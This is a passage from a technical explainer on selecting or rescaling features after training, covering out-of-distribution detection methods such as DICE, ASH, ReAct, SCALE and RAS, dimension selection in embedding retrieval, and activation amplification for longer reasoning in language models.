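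If every feature's signal and noise are known, multiplying each feature by its signal divided by its noise variance does better still, giving a signal-to-noise ratio of 3.91. Deleting features makes most sense when these quantities are unknown and most weak features probably carry only noise, or when the weak features share their noise. If the noise of the hundred weak features rose and fell together, it would add up to 20 instead of 2, and the ratio would drop to 0.4 even with the signal they add.

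### Spotting unfamiliar images

Researchers have tested selecting features after training most thoroughly on unfamiliar inputs. A classifier trained on ImageNet assigns one of its 1,000 classes to any image, even a photograph of a plant that belongs to none of them. Detecting such images requires a score for how familiar an image looks. A common choice is the energy score, the logarithm of the sum of e^f over all class outputs f, which is close to the largest output. The threshold on this score is usually set so that 95% of familiar images pass. For a standard ResNet-50 tested on four collections of unfamiliar images, the false-positive rate, or the share of unfamiliar images that also pass, is 58.4%.

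*DICE* (Sun and Li, 2021) applied the signal-to-noise argument. It averaged each unit's contribution to each class over the training images, kept the 30% of last-layer weights with the largest contributions, and set the rest to zero. The false-positive rate fell to 34.8%. Unfamiliar images activate many units that normally contribute little to a class, and these units' contributions vary widely, so removing them makes the output less noisy.

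The false-positive rate depended heavily on what was removed. Dropping 70% of the units at random, as dropout does, raised it to 83.9%. Removing the smallest weights instead of the smallest contributions gave 52.8%, partly because this keeps large negative weights, whose contributions can also be noisy.

Activation shaping (ASH), introduced by Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, selects separately for each image. In the last layer before the classifier, it

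1. sets the smallest 90% of the image's activations to zero,
2. divides the sum of the activations before this step by the sum afterwards, which gives a ratio r,
3. multiplies the remaining activations by e^r.

This lowered the false-positive rate to 22.8%, and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.1% to 75.0%. The rate was 50.3% without the rescaling and with 60% of the activations removed. Using one threshold for all images instead of one per image gave 54.7%, so most of the gain depended on adapting the selection to the input. Replacing the surviving activations with random numbers between 0 and 10 still gave 45.4% when 65% were removed, so knowing which units are most active is informative even without their exact values.

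In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) did nearly the opposite and clipped the largest activations, capping them at the value that 90% of activations on familiar images stay below. The false-positive rate fell to 31.4%, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points. A cap at the 99th percentile did not reduce accuracy, but the false-positive rate was 44.6%. With a cap at the 65th percentile, the rate was 74.6%, worse than with no cap.

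### Why opposite treatments can both work

Suppose a familiar image activates ten units at 0.8 each, while an unfamiliar one activates two units at 3.6 and eight at 0.1. With outgoing weights of 1, both images produce an output of 8, so the output cannot be used to tell them apart.

| Treatment | Familiar image | Unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 |
| Clip activations at 1 (ReAct) | 8 | 2.8 |
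| Keep only two units | 1.6 | 7.2 |
| Keep two units and rescale (ASH) | 237 | 22 |

Clipping helps because the unfamiliar image's output comes mainly from two unusually large activations. Removing the small activations hurts here because it leaves the unfamiliar image with the higher output, but the rescaling more than reverses this. The ratio r is 5 for the familiar image, whose activations are spread out, and only 1.1 for the unfamiliar one, whose activations are concentrated. In this example, ASH works because its scaling factor is smaller when activations are more concentrated.

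*Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) generalizes this argument and bases a method, SCALE, on it. SCALE computes r as ASH does but multiplies all the activations by e^r and deletes none. Because every activation of an image grows by the same factor, the order of the class outputs hardly changes, and accuracy stayed at 76.2%, compared with 75.5% for ASH. The table gives false-positive rates on a benchmark that separates unfamiliar classes resembling those of ImageNet ("near") from more distant ones ("far").

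| Method | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score alone | 68.6% | 38.4% |
| ReAct | 66.8% | 26.3% |
| ASH | 62.0% | 16.9% |
| SCALE | 59.8% | 16.5% |

The explanation requires familiar images to have more evenly spread activations than unfamiliar ones. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) found that the condition behind Xu and colleagues' proof failed on three of four standard benchmarks. On those three, removing small activations separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than scaling did over a broad range of settings. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, unfamiliar images had weaker top activations than familiar ones, the reverse of the ImageNet pattern.

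### Later methods and other architectures

Guglielmo and Masana's own method, ranked activation shift (RAS), replaces each activation with an average for its rank, instead of keeping or removing the strongest features. It sorts the activations of each of many familiar images, then averages them across images at each rank. For a new image, the most active unit gets the highest average, the second most active gets the next, and so on. If the averages are 5, 3 and 1, then activations of 9, 0.5 and 2 become 5, 1 and 3. The table compares false-positive rates, with the settings of ReAct, ASH and SCALE tuned on held-out unfamiliar images.

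| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score alone | 48.2% | 50.5% | 93.3% | 88.5% |
| ReAct | 51.1% | 42.5% | 64.1% | 66.2% |
| ASH | 77.5% | 35.1% | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| SCALE | 71.8% | 34.0% | 76.5% | 89.5% |
| RAS | 40.2% | 40.9% | 45.3% | 55.2% |

ASH and SCALE did best on ResNet-50, on which researchers usually develop such methods, and badly on several other networks. One reason is that the last layers of ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network) and ViT (a transformer) can have negative activations. For activations of 5, 1, −2 and −3, the total is 1 and the largest is 5, so r is 0.2 and no longer measures concentration. *CORE* (2026) points to a different cause, a normalisation step in transformers that prevents the sparse activations ASH relies on.

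On ImageNet, RAS helped about as much when it only lowered activations above the reference values as when it only raised those below them, and doing both helped more. The researchers attribute the gain mainly to less variable scores. This fits the signal-to-noise account, although RAS does not remove any activations.

Other successors adapt the scaling or combine it with other measures. The method in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adds a distance measure to activation shaping and had a false-positive rate 4.9 points below SCALE's. The shaping alone did poorly on images of textures. *AdaSCALE* (2025) makes the scaling adaptive and notes that earlier activation-based methods generalise poorly across architectures. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the method in *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (October 2026) equals or beats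 rivals that need training data or extra gradient computations, though it uses neither.

### Choosing dimensions in text retrieval

Many search systems convert each query and document into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. They multiply the two lists number by number and rank documents by the sum of the products, so each dimension's product is its contribution to the document's score. Dimension importance estimation (DIME) keeps only the dimensions that matter for a particular query.

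A search system can estimate which embedding dimensions matter most for a query by comparing the query with a document that probably answers it, such as the top result of a first search or a text written by a language model. Suppose the query's embedding is (2, 1, 1) and the document's is (3, 0.5, −1). Multiplying them dimension by dimension gives 6, 0.5 and −1, so the first dimension looks most important. The system then sets the least important dimensions to zero and ranks the documents again. The embedding model does not change.

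*Statistical Foundations of DIME* (2026) proves that these products estimate the squared signal of each dimension, where the signal is the true information need behind the query. If query and document both contain the same signal plus independent noise, the noise averages out. The paper also derives a criterion for how many dimensions to keep, which earlier versions left open. According to its summary of the research, retrieval improves when DIME selects dimensions separately for each query, but gets worse when all embeddings are compressed into the same smaller set of dimensions for every query.

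Judging each dimension separately can still discard too much. In the signal-to-noise example, each weak feature had a squared signal of 0.0025 and a noise variance of 0.04, but the hundred together were worth keeping.

The opposite error is to keep dimensions that are useless for ranking. *ECLIPSE* (2024) attributes this error to DIME's use of only relevant documents. If an irrelevant document also has a 3 in the first dimension, that dimension adds 6 to both documents' scores and cannot separate them. ECLIPSE therefore also uses irrelevant documents. *Learning to Select* (2026) trains a small model to predict the important dimensions from the query alone. During training, a dimension counts as important if it contributes more to the scores of relevant documents than to those of misleading ones. This method needs no first search but requires labelled examples.

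### Amplifying activations in language models

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Control for Efficiently Eliciting Long Chain-of-thought Ability of Language Models*, strengthened a few activations and left the rest in place. Models usually learn to write long chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning before an answer, through costly further training. The researchers compared activations on a few contrasting examples and found a small set in the last few layers that strongly affects how long the model reasons and how often it checks its own work. Amplifying these activations while the model ran, and inserting the word "wait" into its text, lengthened the reasoning and raised accuracy without further training.

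The method also inserts "wait", so the gain is not evidence that amplification alone helps. The researchers also chose the activations by their effect on reasoning, not by their size. A rule that picked the largest activations would select the massive activations described earlier, whatever the task.

Zhao and colleagues also trained only an amplification module for the last layer and a few LoRA layers. This did better on reasoning benchmarks than ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, with far fewer trained parameters. Here too, amplification relied on abilities the model already had, and the rest of the network still did most of the computation.

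### Accuracy and tuning

Deleting activations can lower ordinary accuracy. ASH lowered it by about one point when it removed 90% of activations, but to 65% when it removed 99%. The choice of layer matters even more. When Djurisic and colleagues removed 90% of the activations in an early block of the ResNet-50, accuracy dropped to 29%. Rescaling in the third of its four blocks reduced accuracy to 5%, although the same rescaling worked well in the last layer.

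A detector can compute the familiarity score from the selected activations and then use the original last layer to classify the images that pass, as both Sun and Li and the ReAct paper suggest. This leaves the classification of those images unchanged but requires running the last layer twice. The detector still rejects 5% of familiar images because the threshold is set to accept only 95% of them.

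ReAct, ASH and SCALE each have a percentile that must be tuned, and the best value depends on the unfamiliar images, which nobody knows in advance. In the ReAct experiments, the percentile was tuned on images of random noise to avoid using the test images. Benchmarks now often include a separate set of unfamiliar photographs for tuning, so a method may perform better on the benchmark than in use if its real inputs differ from those photographs.

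### Selection after regularised training

No published experiment appears to have trained the same network with and without dropout or weight decay and then compared how well feature selection works. The four-feature model gives an idea of what to expect. Suppose each contribution has independent noise equal to 20% of its size, and a rule keeps only the feature with the largest contribution.

| Training | Signal-to-noise ratio, all features | Signal-to-noise ratio, one feature |
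|---|---|---|
| L1 | 5 | 5 |
| L2 | 6.5 | 5 |
| Dropout | 10 | 5 |

Selection loses the most after dropout because it undoes the even split across features. It is also safer after dropout, because whichever feature the rule picks is as good as the others, while after L1 only one choice works. The example has no useless features, so it shows only what is lost through selection. If dropout also leads a network to use irrelevant features, as it did in the linear model when they fitted by chance, selection has more noise to remove.

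The ranking method also affects which units are selected. ASH ranks units by activation and ignores their outgoing weights, so it cannot identify the three dominant units in the earlier credit-scoring network, where all activations are equal. Ranking units by contribution, as Sun and Li do, identifies them.

The closest experiment is in *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), which tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different methods, retuning the detectors for each network. ReAct, ASH and SCALE did best or nearly best on the plainly trained network. Strong regularisation with MixUp, which blends pairs of images, or CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, made the activations sparser and narrowed the range of the largest outputs. This made familiar and unfamiliar images harder to tell apart.

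SCALE still had the best average rank across all 56 networks, so activation-based methods remained useful despite regularisation. But the combination of training method and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in detection performance, more than either factor alone. The experiment did not vary dropout or weight decay separately, so it shows only that some regularisers can disturb the activation patterns that selection depends on.

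Two smaller results involve dropout and weight decay directly, though neither tests feature selection. In *Generalized ODIN* (2020), training with a dropout rate of 0.7 improved several detectors of unfamiliar images but worsened two distance-based ones, possibly because masking part of the features distorts distances. Xu and colleagues found that a weight decay of only 0.000005 improved detection when they fine-tuned a network for use with SCALE.

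For strongly regularised networks, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors that use distances or statistics of many features, because these depend less on particular activation patterns. Anyone who prefers to select activations should retune the threshold for that network and test the detector again.
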